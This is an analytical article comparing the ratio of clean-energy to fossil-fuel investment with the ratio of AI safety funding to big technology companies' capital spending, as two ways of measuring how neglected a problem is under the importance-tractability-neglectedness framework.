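# Clean-to-fossil investment and AI safety-to-capabilities spending as measures of neglect

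## Neglectedness and the two spending ratios

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem already receives. The term comes from cause prioritisation, the practice of comparing the world's problems to find where more money or work would do the most good. People in the effective altruism movement, who try to choose charities and careers by their likely impact, treat it as a guide to what one more dollar or worker would achieve. The usual measure is the world's annual spending on solving the problem. Another is that sum divided by the world's annual spending on whatever drives the problem.

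The second method gives very different results for energy and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that investment this year will be about $2.2 trillion in clean energy, including grids, nuclear power and efficiency as well as renewables, and $1.2 trillion in oil, gas and coal, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. For AI, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of $1 billion a year for work on aligning and controlling AI systems. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the 2026 capital expenditure plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion, mainly for data centres and the chips in them. The ratio of the first figure to the second is roughly 1 to 730. No published work seems to compare the energy and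 AI ratios, which are compiled by energy analysts and by people who study or fund AI safety, respectively.

### Three factors that multiply to good per dollar

The idea of neglectedness comes from a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, then adopted. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each is a fraction:

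- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" between the first and second, and "% increase in resources" between the second and third. This leaves good done / extra dollar, the marginal value of money spent on the problem, which is what a donor wants to know.

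Suppose the world spends $100 million a year fighting a disease, and ending the disease would save a million years of healthy life. Removing each percentage point of the disease would then save 10,000 years. Suppose also that a 1% rise in spending removes a tenth of a percentage point. An extra $1 million is a 1% rise, so it would save 1,000 years. If the world were already spending $200 million, the same $1 million would be only a 0.5% rise and, with the other two factors unchanged, would save 500 years.

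The third factor, then, is one divided by current spending. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* converts it into a score that rises by two points for every tenfold drop in spending. A problem with direct spending of $100 million a year scores 6, one with $1 billion scores 4, and one with $100 billion scores 0. The same page defines tractability, under the name "solvability", as the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve.

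*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* warns that effective altruists do not use "neglectedness" to mean that nobody is working on a problem, and defines it as the good an additional person would do. This definition merges the indicator with what it is supposed to indicate. It is better to keep them separate, because it is an open question which count of spending best predicts marginal value.

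### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

Spending can indicate marginal value because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, which is extremely effective, but which governments and large foundations already pursue vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. Low spending is a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons; it is a warning if they looked hard and found nothing worth funding. 80,000 Hours thinks society is far from efficient at doing good, so it counts neglect in a problem's favour, other things equal.

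In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt argued that returns across a whole field should diminish roughly logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources yields about the same benefit. The argument treats a field as a large collection of separate problems whose costs range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. It assumes that benefits have no strong connection with costs and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. If researchers start with the cheapest problems, solving a batch that costs about $1 million apiece might take $50 million. The next batch has as many problems, but each costs ten times as much, so it would take $500 million to get about the same total benefit.

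In symbols, let R be yearly spending, and let the fraction of the problem solved be k ln R plus a constant. The slope of that curve is k/R. If V is the value of solving the whole problem, the next dollar is worth

V × k / R

which is the three-factor formula again, with V as importance, k as tractability and 1/R as neglectedness. Double the spending, and the next dollar does half as much good. For two problems with equal V and k, the one with a hundredth of the funding offers a hundred times the return.

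Cotton-Barratt found that the 1/R rule roughly holds when researchers pick problems by benefit per unit of cost, but weakens if they know nothing and spread their effort evenly over every problem. In a model of the second case, with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cuts the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, where the rule predicts 2. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the discrepancy was mostly an artefact, because real fields open up new questions as they grow, but accepted that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. A companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), cites data on drug approvals, experience curves and historical research progress in support of the rule. The rule is less reliable for AI safety, which is a young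 field, than for energy investment, which is mature.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours overrates neglectedness. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing that factor in the framework with "leverage", which measures how existing work changes the cost-effectiveness of additional work. According to the EA Forum entry, their version also covers problems with constant or increasing returns, where a low R is not a reason to prioritize the problem.

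### Two measures of neglect

The absolute measure of neglectedness, R in the formula, is total yearly spending on solving a problem. The ratio measure divides spending on solving the problem by spending that drives it. On both measures, a lower number means more neglect.

Absolute spending and the spending ratio can rank problems in opposite orders. In one invented case, governments spend $10 million a year clearing algae from a lake, while investors put $5 million a year into the fertiliser plants whose runoff feeds the algae. In another, conservation agencies spend $500 million a year protecting an ocean fishery, while fishing companies spend $50 billion a year on new boats. On the absolute measure, the lake is fifty times more neglected, and if the two problems are equally important and tractable, logarithmic returns imply that the next dollar does fifty times as much good there. On the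 ratio measure, the fishery is 200 times more neglected, because the ratio of protective to harmful spending is 1 to 100 for the fishery and 2 to 1 for the lake.

The formula seems at first to support the absolute measure, because none of its three fractions has a separate term for spending that drives a problem. The only money 80,000 Hours discusses outside the direct count is money that helps by accident, such as funding for general biomedical research, which is probably responsible for most progress against ageing. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness because it is hard to measure, and corrects for it under solvability, since doubling the direct effort solves less when others have already tried the promising approaches. Money that makes a problem worse could presumably enter the same way, through a larger V or a different k. Anyone who prefers the ratio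 measure has to explain why this harmful spending deserves a more prominent role than that. They also have to deal with the fact that the ratio doesn't change when both sides double their spending, even though the value of the next dollar would halve under the simple logarithmic model.

The two real ratios are natural to compare because each sets yearly spending on a remedy against yearly spending on the activity behind a global risk, and because spending on the two activities is similar ($1.2 trillion for fossil fuels and about $730 billion for the four companies' capital expenditure). Clean energy receives about 2,200 times as much money as AI alignment and control, and the clean-to-fossil ratio is about 1,300 times the safety-to-capabilities ratio, so in this case AI safety is more neglected than clean energy on both the absolute measure and the ratio measure.

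Even the absolute measure, which looks like the simpler of the two, depends heavily on scope. A chart in 80,000 Hours' current guide puts climate change spending at $100 billion, counting government and grant funding, while the guide's text gives $1.6 trillion for all climate finance and $6–10 billion for philanthropy alone. Counting only philanthropy therefore makes climate change look more than a hundred times as neglected as counting all climate finance does. The $1 billion figure for AI is also rough, and 80,000 Hours deliberately set it high.

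### The 2022 comparison

For some years, writers have cited AI capabilities spending as evidence that AI safety is neglected. A prominent example is Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), the problem profile that 80,000 Hours used to introduce newcomers to the subject. Under the heading "Neglectedness", Hilton estimated that the world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and compared this with the billions it spent on advancing AI capabilities. He also estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Hilton said on the EA Forum that this count excluded people still training for such work, and even the time spent writing the profile.

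"Billions" covered a very wide range. Hilton started from the AI company DeepMind's 2020 expenses, around £1 billion, and guessed that DeepMind accounted for a tenth of all capabilities spending, which gives £10 billion. The lower bound was $1 billion and the upper bound was $340 billion, the revenue of the whole AI sector in 2021. Against $50 million for risk reduction, the ratios are 1 to 20 at the lower bound, near 1 to 250 at the central guess, and 1 to 6,800 at the upper bound. (A note to the profile puts the lower bound at about 100 times the spending on risk reduction, but on the profile's own figures it is 20 times.) Hilton explained that the range was so wide because it is unclear which research advances dangerous capabilities, and whether better hardware or data collection should count.

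The profile did not say what the capabilities figure contributed to the estimate of neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours' own definition did not use it. The profile's replacement, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025), argued for neglect by headcount, comparing the few thousand people working on major AI risks with the 3,000–4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. The current 80,000 Hours guide calls the roughly 1,000 people doing alignment and control research a tiny number next to both the hundreds of billions of dollars going into more powerful AI and the millions of people working on climate change or global health. It does not make a similar comparison between climate spending and investment in fossil fuels.

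A funder could reach opposite conclusions about whether the case for giving to AI safety has weakened since 2020, depending on the measure. On the absolute measure, AI safety has become about twenty times less neglected, as spending rose from $50 million to roughly $1 billion. On the ratio measure, it may have become more neglected, with the ratio falling from Hilton's central estimate of 1:250 to about 1:730. The change in the ratio is much less certain, because the older figure uses a guess at capabilities spending, the newer one uses four companies' capital expenditure, and 1:730 is well inside Hilton's original range.

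One could count only spending on the problem, as the 1/R rule suggests, and treat the hundreds of billions going into data centres as evidence about the problem's size or difficulty. One could also compare spending on the problem with spending that drives it, on the theory that a remedy has to keep pace with the problem. A third option is to set both counts aside and judge by results. Energy shows why somemight prefer this option. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026) reports that clean energy investment reached a record $2.1 trillion in 2025, while global greenhouse gas emissions only levelled off and the world remained on track for around 2.5°C of warming.

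## The ratio of clean-energy to fossil-fuel investment

The two sums in the energy ratio come from the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the eleventh edition of a yearly estimate of what governments, companies and households spend on energy equipment and infrastructure. The total for 2026 is $3.4 trillion, 5% more than in 2025. The IEA rounds both the $2.2 trillion for clean energy and the $1.2 trillion for fossil fuels to the nearest hundred billion, so the ratio of 1.8 to 1 could be as low as 1.7 or almost as high as 2.

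The 2026 values on the IEA's *Investment* page are estimates that the IEA released in May, during a conflict in the Middle East that had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Investors had committed about three-quarters of the year's spending well before the conflict began, so the estimates are firmer than readers might expect from the timing.

| Clean energy, 2026 | $ billion | Fossil fuels, 2026 | $ billion |
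|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | 665 | Oil supply | just under 500 |
| Grids | 550 | Natural gas supply | 330 |
| Electrification | about 400 | Coal supply | 180 |
| Efficiency | 350 | Power plants burning fossil fuels | about 200 |
| Battery storage | over 100 | | |
| Nuclear power | over 80 | | |
| Low-emissions fuels | about 30 | | |

Two of these entries come from subtraction. The IEA expects $1.6 trillion to go to electricity supply, or $2 trillion with electrification included, and the entry for electrification (replacing things like petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones) is the difference. The entry for fossil-fuelled power plants is what remains of the $1.2 trillion after subtracting fuel supply. Gas-fired plants make up nearly $120 billion of that remainder.

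### How the IEA counts investment

Investment here means capital spending on physical assets, which the IEA counts differently depending on the type of asset (*Tracking energy investment*, 2026). The IEA spreads a power plant's cost evenly from the year of the final investment decision to the year the plant starts running. A $3 billion plant approved in 2024 and opened in 2026 would add $1 billion to investment in each of the three years. For oil and gas fields, the IEA counts the money as companies spend it, including spending to maintain output from existing fields. The oil and gas estimates rely on the announced spending plans of about 90 companies.

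For efficiency and electrification, the IEA counts only the extra cost over a baseline. If an electric car costs $35,000 and a comparable petrol car $30,000, buying the electric car adds $5,000 to clean energy investment. Buying the petrol car would add nothing to fossil investment, because the IEA classes all the end-use investment it counts as clean. The IEA also leaves out cases where the cleaner choice costs less than the baseline, so an electric car that costs no more than its petrol equivalent adds nothing to clean energy investment. In China, the largest market, this is already true of many models. The IEA calls its efficiency estimate "not definitive".

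Finally, the IEA converts everything into 2025 dollars at 2025 exchange rates, so that inflation does not distort comparisons between years.

Investments are mostly classified as one would expect. Nuclear power counts as clean, as do gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Other gas plants count as fossil. The most debatable choice is to count the whole electricity grid as clean, even though power lines also carry electricity from coal and gas plants.

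### Oil, gas and coal in 2026

Spending on fossil fuel supply will be just over $1 trillion, back at its 2024 level after falling nearly 3% in 2025. This includes wells, mines, pipelines and refineries, but not power plants. Spending on oil, gas and coal is moving in different directions.

Oil investment is falling for the third year in a row, by about 3%. Higher prices have raised most producers' revenues, but companies have barely changed their plans for 2026. They don't know how long the price spike will last, projects take years, and offshore rigs are scarce. Gas investment is rising by more than 10%, to its highest level in a decade, largely because of new plants in the United States and Qatar that liquefy gas for export. Coal investment is the highest since 2012. China accounts for nearly 70% of it, and its spending on steam coal has almost doubled in ten years. India's coal investment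 has tripled over the same period, but the total outside China is falling.

Oil and gas investment are each still about a quarter below their 2015 levels, without adjusting for the figures being in different years' prices. Voronoi's *Changing Global Energy Investment Flows*, a user-made chart of IEA data, gives $679 billion for oil and $433 billion for gas in 2015.

### The ratio since 2015

In 2015, clean energy received 44% of energy investment, a ratio of 0.8 to 1, according to Lautec's *Clean Energy Investment is on the Rise* (2025), a consultancy's summary of IEA figures. The ratio passed one in 2016, according to McCarthy (2025), in *Chart*, also using IEA data.

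| Year | Clean-to-fossil ratio on IEA figures |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2016 | just above 1 to 1 |
| 2018 | about 1 to 1 |
| 2023 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2024 | almost 2 to 1 |
| 2025 | 2 to 1 when first published, about 1.8 to 1 after revision |
| 2026 | 1.8 to 1 |

These values come from several editions of the IEA's report, so small differences between neighbouring years, such as the apparent fall after 2025, mean little. The IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025) gave $2.2 trillion for clean energy and $1.1 trillion for fossil fuels, or exactly 2 to 1. Less rounded figures in aggregoctt's *Clean energy investment hits new highs and shows no sign of slowing* (2025), a reposted news article, were $2.15 trillion and $1.15 trillion, or 1.9 to 1. The 2026 edition puts this year's growth at about 6% for clean energy investment and 5% for all energy investment. Working backwards from those rates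 gives about $2.1 trillion for clean energy and nearly $1.2 trillion for fossil fuels in 2025, so the ratio has hardly changed.

The crossing in 2016 was due in large part to a fall in fossil fuel investment. Capital spending on oil and gas fell by 38% between 2014 and 2016, according to Engineering News' coverage of the IEA's report, *Clean energy’s global investment share grew to record 43% in 2016* (2017). Since 2015, growth in clean energy has changed the ratio more than the decline in fossil fuels has. The launch slides for the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) put total energy investment in 2015 at $2.6 trillion. With the 44% share, that implies about $1.1 trillion for clean energy and $1.5 trillion for fossil fuels. Clean energy investment has since almost doubled, and fossil fuel investment has fallen by nearly a fifth.

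Even the year in which clean-energy investment overtook fossil-fuel investment depends on the definition. In its 2017 report, the IEA put low-carbon energy, including electricity networks, at 43% of investment in energy supply in 2016, a ratio of about 0.75 to 1. That count left out efficiency and electrification, which the IEA now includes. The research firm BloombergNEF also publishes a comparison limited to supply, in which investment in clean energy and grids exceeded investment in fossil fuels in 2025 for only the second year in a row (Canary Media, 2026).

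### Other definitions

The IEA's components make it possible to work out how far the 2026 ratio depends on what goes into it.

| What is compared | $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All clean energy to all fossil fuels | 2,200 to 1,200 | 1.8 to 1 |
| The same, without efficiency | 1,850 to 1,200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The same, without grids | 1,650 to 1,200 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Half of grid spending moved to the fossil side | 1,925 to 1,475 | 1.3 to 1 |
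| Without efficiency or electrification | 1,450 to 1,200 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Without grids or efficiency | 1,300 to 1,200 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Renewable power alone to all fossil fuels | 665 to 1,200 | 0.55 to 1 |
| Renewable and nuclear power to fossil-fuelled power plants | 745 to about 200 | about 3.7 to 1 |

Excluding both grids and efficiency makes clean-energy investment almost equal to fossil-fuel investment. This understates clean-energy investment, because wind and solar farms are of little use without lines to carry their power, and much of the new grid spending is for them. Moving half of the grid spending to the fossil side is arbitrary, but it probably reflects how people use the grid better than assigning all of it to one side.

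The case for leaving out efficiency and electrification is stronger, because nothing on the fossil side corresponds to them. The IEA counts part of the price of an electric car but no part of the price of a petrol car. Without these categories the ratio is 1.2 to 1. BloombergNEF's supply comparison gives a similar ratio of 1.1 to 1 for 2025, with $1.293 trillion for clean energy supply and $1.191 trillion for fossil fuel supply, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Global Energy Transition Investment Grew in 2025 Despite Major Obstacles*.

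Counting electric vehicles more broadly raises the ratio instead. BloombergNEF (2026) put total investment in the energy transition at $2.3 trillion in 2025, close to the IEA's clean energy total, but $893 billion of it went to electrified transport, more than twice the IEA's figure for electrification of every kind. Replacing the IEA's electrification figure with BloombergNEF's transport figure would raise the 2026 ratio to about 2.2 to 1.

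The ratio is lowest, at 0.55 to 1, when investment in renewable power is compared with investment in all fossil fuels. That comparison is uneven because renewable power plants only make electricity, while most oil goes into vehicles, ships, aircraft and chemicals, and much gas goes into heating. In the power sector alone, where the comparison is fairer, clean-energy investment far exceeds fossil-fuel investment.

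Clean power's investment lead over fossil-fuelled power has narrowed since 2024. The IEA's *The world now invests almost twice as much in clean energy* (2024) put the ratio at roughly 2 to 1 in 2015 and projected 10 to 1 for 2024. In 2026 it cannot be much above 6 to 1, even counting only the $120 billion for gas plants and leaving out coal. Orders for gas plants reached a 25-year high in 2025, with demand from American data centres a major factor, while spending on renewables has fallen since 2024. Revisions to the data between editions may explain some of the change.

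### A misleading comparison

Changing definitions between years can exaggerate the shift. In *Clean energy just hit record investment*, an article for the climate campaign group 350.org, Singhal (2026) wrote that renewables received one sixth of energy investment in 2015, about $290 billion out of $1.8 trillion, and that clean energy now receives two-thirds. Because the first share is for renewables and the second is for clean energy, reading them as a single series would wrongly suggest that clean energy's share has quadrupled.

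*New Renewables Outpacing Rising Electricity Demand For The First Time* (CleanTechnica, 2016) shows that the $290 billion covers renewable power alone. The two-thirds share also includes grids, storage, nuclear power, efficiency and electrification. Renewable power alone accounts for $665 billion of the $3.4 trillion in 2026, or about 20%, up from about 16%. The share for clean energy as a whole did not quadruple, but it rose from 44% to 65%, a large increase of about half.

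Even the step from 16% to 20% is approximate, because the $1.8 trillion total comes from the IEA's 2016 report and the current series gives $2.6 trillion for the same year. Singhal added a footnote explaining that the 2026 figure includes nuclear power, storage, grids and low-emissions fuels. The article still describes renewables as attracting nearly twice as much investment as fossil fuels, but renewable power attracts a little over half as much.

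### Regional differences

The ratio varies widely between regions. The IEA gives each region's shares of the world's clean energy and fossil fuel investment in 2026, based on what it expected before the conflict, and the regional ratios can be calculated from those shares.

| Region | Share of clean energy investment | Share of fossil fuel investment | Clean-to-fossil ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 2% | roughly 17 to 1 |
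| Japan and Korea | 5% | 1% | roughly 9 to 1 |
| China | 30% | 22% | 2.5 to 1 |
| India | 5% | 5% | 1.8 to 1 |
| United States | 17% | 20% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Southeast Asia | 3% | 4% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4% | 9% | 0.8 to 1 |
| Africa | 2% | 5% | 0.7 to 1 |
| Russia, the Caucasus and Central Asia | 2% | 7% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Middle East | 2% | 13% | 0.3 to 1 |

Shares of 1% or 2% are too coarse to give precise ratios. The European ratio could be as low as 12 to 1 or well over 20 to 1.

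In emerging and developing economies other than China, which have two-thirds of the world's population, the combined ratio is about 0.8 to 1, the same as the world ratio in 2015. One reason the ratio is low is that several of these countries produce oil and gas for export, so their investment supplies drivers and power stations elsewhere. Europe's ratio is raised by its importing most of its oil and gas, because foreign companies' spending on drilling for European customers counts towards the exporters' ratios. A regional ratio therefore shows where the assets are, and is a poor guide to whose consumption pays for them.

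The cost of borrowing is another reason. Companies in developing economies pay at least twice as much for finance as those in rich countries and China. This adds more to the cost of solar and wind farms, which need most of their money at the start, than to the cost of plants that spend mainly on fuel.

Within the power sector, where exports matter less, the gap is narrower but still large. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2025* (2025), the ratio of spending on low-emissions generation and batteries to spending on fossil-fuelled generation was 12 to 1 in advanced economies, 6 to 1 in China and 2 to 1 in other developing economies. In the US, however, the IEA expects investment in fossil-fuelled power to rise by about 60% in 2026 and investment in low-emissions power to fall by 6%.

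### What capital spending leaves out

The IEA's totals exclude research and development, operation and maintenance, financing costs, and mergers and acquisitions. Because they measure spending, they also understate the growth in solar capacity. Solar investment rose from $170 billion in 2015 to $400 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.4, but the capacity added each year rose more than tenfold, from 55 to 580 gigawatts, because the cost per gigawatt fell from about $3 billion to $0.7 billion. At 2015 costs, the panels installed in 2025 would have cost about $1.7 trillion, more than all fossil fuel investment. The totals overstate the growth in grids, since part of this year's 20% rise in spending reflects higher prices for transformers and cables.

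The largest omission is what people and companies spend on fossil fuels each year. A solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run, while a gas plant needs fuel for as long as it operates. Suppose a solar farm costs $2 billion, and a gas plant costs $1 billion and burns $300 million of gas a year for 25 years. The ratio of clean to fossil spending is 2 to 1 if only construction is counted, but 2 to 8.5 if the gas is included. The IEA's fossil total includes only the part of that fuel spending that producers reinvest in wells and pipelines.

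The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $70 a barrel would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. That is more than all clean energy investment and over twice the $1.2 trillion invested in fossil fuels, and it excludes spending on gas and coal. Adding the $2.6 trillion to the $1.2 trillion would count some money twice, because oil companies pay for new wells out of what their customers pay them. But the ratio of clean energy investment to everything people spend on keeping fossil fuels in use is well below one.

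The ratio also omits the fuel purchases that clean energy makes unnecessary. The IEA estimates that clean energy investment over the previous decade saved China, the European Union, Japan and Korea, Southeast Asia and India about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025. Some people dispute whether investment that pays for itself counts as climate spending, and the IEA acknowledged in its 2025 edition that cutting emissions is often not the main motive.

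## AI safety funding against AI capital expenditure

No organization tracks both AI safety and capabilities spending the way the IEA tracks clean and fossil energy investment, so the ratio has to be estimated from company forecasts and grant records. The company figures are much more certain. The top of the forecast range for 2026 is less than 3% above the bottom, while estimates of yearly safety funding run from $220 million to $1.8 billion, depending on the year and on what they count.

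### The four companies' capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft all plan to spend more in 2026 than they did in January. Fitzgerald gives these forecasts:

| Company | January forecast, $ billion | October forecast, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
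| Total | about 640 | 720–740 |

The rise since January, about $90 billion, is fifty times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety this year.

The companies' own statements support the totals. Amazon told investors in October that it still expected to spend about $220 billion, and Alphabet left its range unchanged. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October forecast for each company. Microsoft cut its planned $175 billion by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data centre capacity late.

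By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion. To meet their forecasts they need to spend another $205–225 billion, about as much as they spent in the third quarter. Alphabet and Meta would have to spend much more than they did that quarter. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needs to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth (see also Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta spent $34.9 billion and needs to spend at least $49 billion. Either could miss its forecast, but a shortfall of $20 billion would change the ratio by less than 3%.

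The four forecasts cover only part of capabilities spending. They leave out every other company and country, researchers' pay, electricity, and some data centres that these same companies will use. Meta, for instance, owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, none of which counts as capital expenditure until the company takes delivery.

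### How much of it makes AI more powerful

Other parts of the $730 billion have little to do with AI. Amazon builds warehouses as well as data centres, and its cloud computing business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet's spending is more closely tied to AI than Amazon's. It told investors that the vast majority went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

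*Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* is one of the few attempts to separate AI from other capital spending. It puts big technology companies' AI-related capital spending at roughly $180 billion in 2024 and $250–280 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies' total capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024, so the AI share would be around 72%. This is weak evidence, since the AI estimates are one author's and may cover a different set of companies. If the share is the same in 2026, AI accounts for about $525 billion of the $730 billion.

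Even that includes chips used only to answer customers' questions, not to train new models. Meta told investors that just running its AI system Muse takes a great deal of computing. The forecasts don't divide spending between training and serving customers, so any split is a guess. If half of the AI spending goes to serving customers, about $260 billion remains. A good argument against subtracting the customers' half is that companies can move many of the same chips between the two uses, and customers' payments help finance the next model.

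Safety grants and capital expenditure also cover different lengths of time. A safety grant mostly pays salaries and is spent within a year or a few years. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last from seven to 40. If all four companies split their spending this way and the data centres last 20 years, the $730 billion buys assets that lose about $92 billion in value a year. The companies' total yearly computing cost is higher because they still use older equipment, but it is well below $730 billion while spending grows this fast. Capital expenditure measures how fast the companies are adding capacity, which may be the better comparison with safety work if the worry is about future systems.

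### Philanthropy

Most of the traceable money for AI safety comes from a few foundations and donors. The figures below combine published grants, funders' plans and some estimates. They cover only AI safety, defined broadly to include policy work and training new researchers.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
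| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller funds | about 15 | about 40 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

The 2025 column is fairly reliable, though perhaps too low, because the figure for Coefficient Giving includes only the grants it has made public. The 2026 column is much less certain. The $350 million for Longview, which advises large donors, is double what it directed in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all causes, and $250 million is an estimate of the share for "AI resilience". That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

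People disagree about which work counts as safety, and a stricter definition gives a much lower total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts its model of future funding from $220 million of "strict" AI safety philanthropy in 2025, 40% of the broad total. 80,000 Hours' figure of $1 billion, which covers only alignment and control, lies between the strict total for 2025 and the broad total for 2026.

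### Governments and companies

Governments began funding AI safety substantially in 2023, and their published programmes since then total about $310 million. The largest are $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation have contributed smaller sums. Many of these programmes last several years. If the total were spread over three years, governments would provide about $100 million a year, and combined funding from philanthropy and government would reach nearly $2 billion in 2026.

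The biggest unknown is how much AI companies spend on their own safety research. One can estimate it for 2023 by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. With 5–20 safety researchers each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 10–40 at Anthropic and 5–15 at Conjecture, a London start-up, this gives about $32 million, with a range of $19–54 million. Even for 2023, doubling salaries probably underestimates the costs of companies that run experiments on large models.

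There is no equivalent total for 2026, and any estimate would depend heavily on how much computing capacity Anthropic and its rivals set aside for safety. A company that gave 2% of a $50 billion computing budget to safety would spend $1 billion on it, as much as 80,000 Hours estimates for the whole field. The usual totals could therefore be far too low, and grant records cannot show by how much.

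### Growth since 2017

The whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. Donors in the effective altruism movement gave about $40 million in 2019, and estimates for 2020 range from $10 million to $50 million.

In 2023, AI safety funding was around $125 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, about $4 million. Companies, universities, government grants and individual donors provided the other $45 million. Funding was uneven from year to year. The FTX Future Fund gave perhaps $32 million between February and August 2022, then closed in November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy's giving fell from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023, but this may mean little because it often pays for several years' work at once.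 Its $11 million grant to a research centre at Berkeley, for example, was for five years.

The same problem affects the newest figures. If Coefficient Giving awards $1 billion in 2026, the recipients will spend some of it in 2027 and later. Spending on safety work in 2026, excluding companies' own spending, is therefore probably lower than the grant totals suggest.

### Weiss-Blatt's map

The largest total in circulation, nearly $3 billion, comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field whom Fortune (2025) calls a tech-culture scholar. Weiss-Blatt's map, published in October 2026, traces the money behind hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Set against $730 billion, the total would give a ratio of about 1 to 243, three times the usual figure. But the total includes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving,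 so it does not measure annual spending.

Cumulative totals of AI safety funding include past grants, so they rise even in a year when donors give less. Techdirt's *2023* gave a total of half a billion dollars for effective altruism's funding of the field since 2014, an average of about $50 million a year. By November 2025, Weiss-Blatt's figure for a small circle of donors was over $1 billion, according to Fortune.

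Adding up what AI safety funders spend can count the same dollar twice when one funder gives money to another. The Long-Term Future Fund has received around half of its money from Open Philanthropy, which also paid $5 million of a $20 million safety programme at the National Science Foundation. A sum of what all three give away will count this money once for Open Philanthropy and again for the organisation that passed it on.

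Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a new foundation, which grants $30 million to researchers this year and plans to grant the other $70 million later. Adding the gift, the grants and the plans gives $200 million, but researchers have received only $30 million. A real gift of this kind came in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all the AI safety philanthropy of 2025. If the institute spends a tenth of the gift each year, it adds less than $70 million to the yearly total.

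The map is still useful for showing who finances whom, because it records transfers, but it does not measure yearly spending.

### The range of ratios, and 1 to 10,000

Combining the possible figures for each side gives the following ratios for 2026.

| Yearly safety spending | Against all capital spending ($730 billion) | Against the AI part ($525 billion) | Against half of the AI part ($260 billion) |
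|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 to 1,460 | 1 to 1,050 | 1 to 520 |
| $1 billion | 1 to 730 | 1 to 525 | 1 to 260 |
| $1.8 billion | 1 to 410 | 1 to 290 | 1 to 140 |
| $3 billion | 1 to 243 | 1 to 175 | 1 to 87 |

The $3 billion row is included because of Weiss-Blatt's total, though actual safety spending could be that high if companies spend enough on their own safety research. The first two rows of the first column are the most useful to compare with other people's figures, most of which also measure a narrow count of safety work against a broad count of AI spending.

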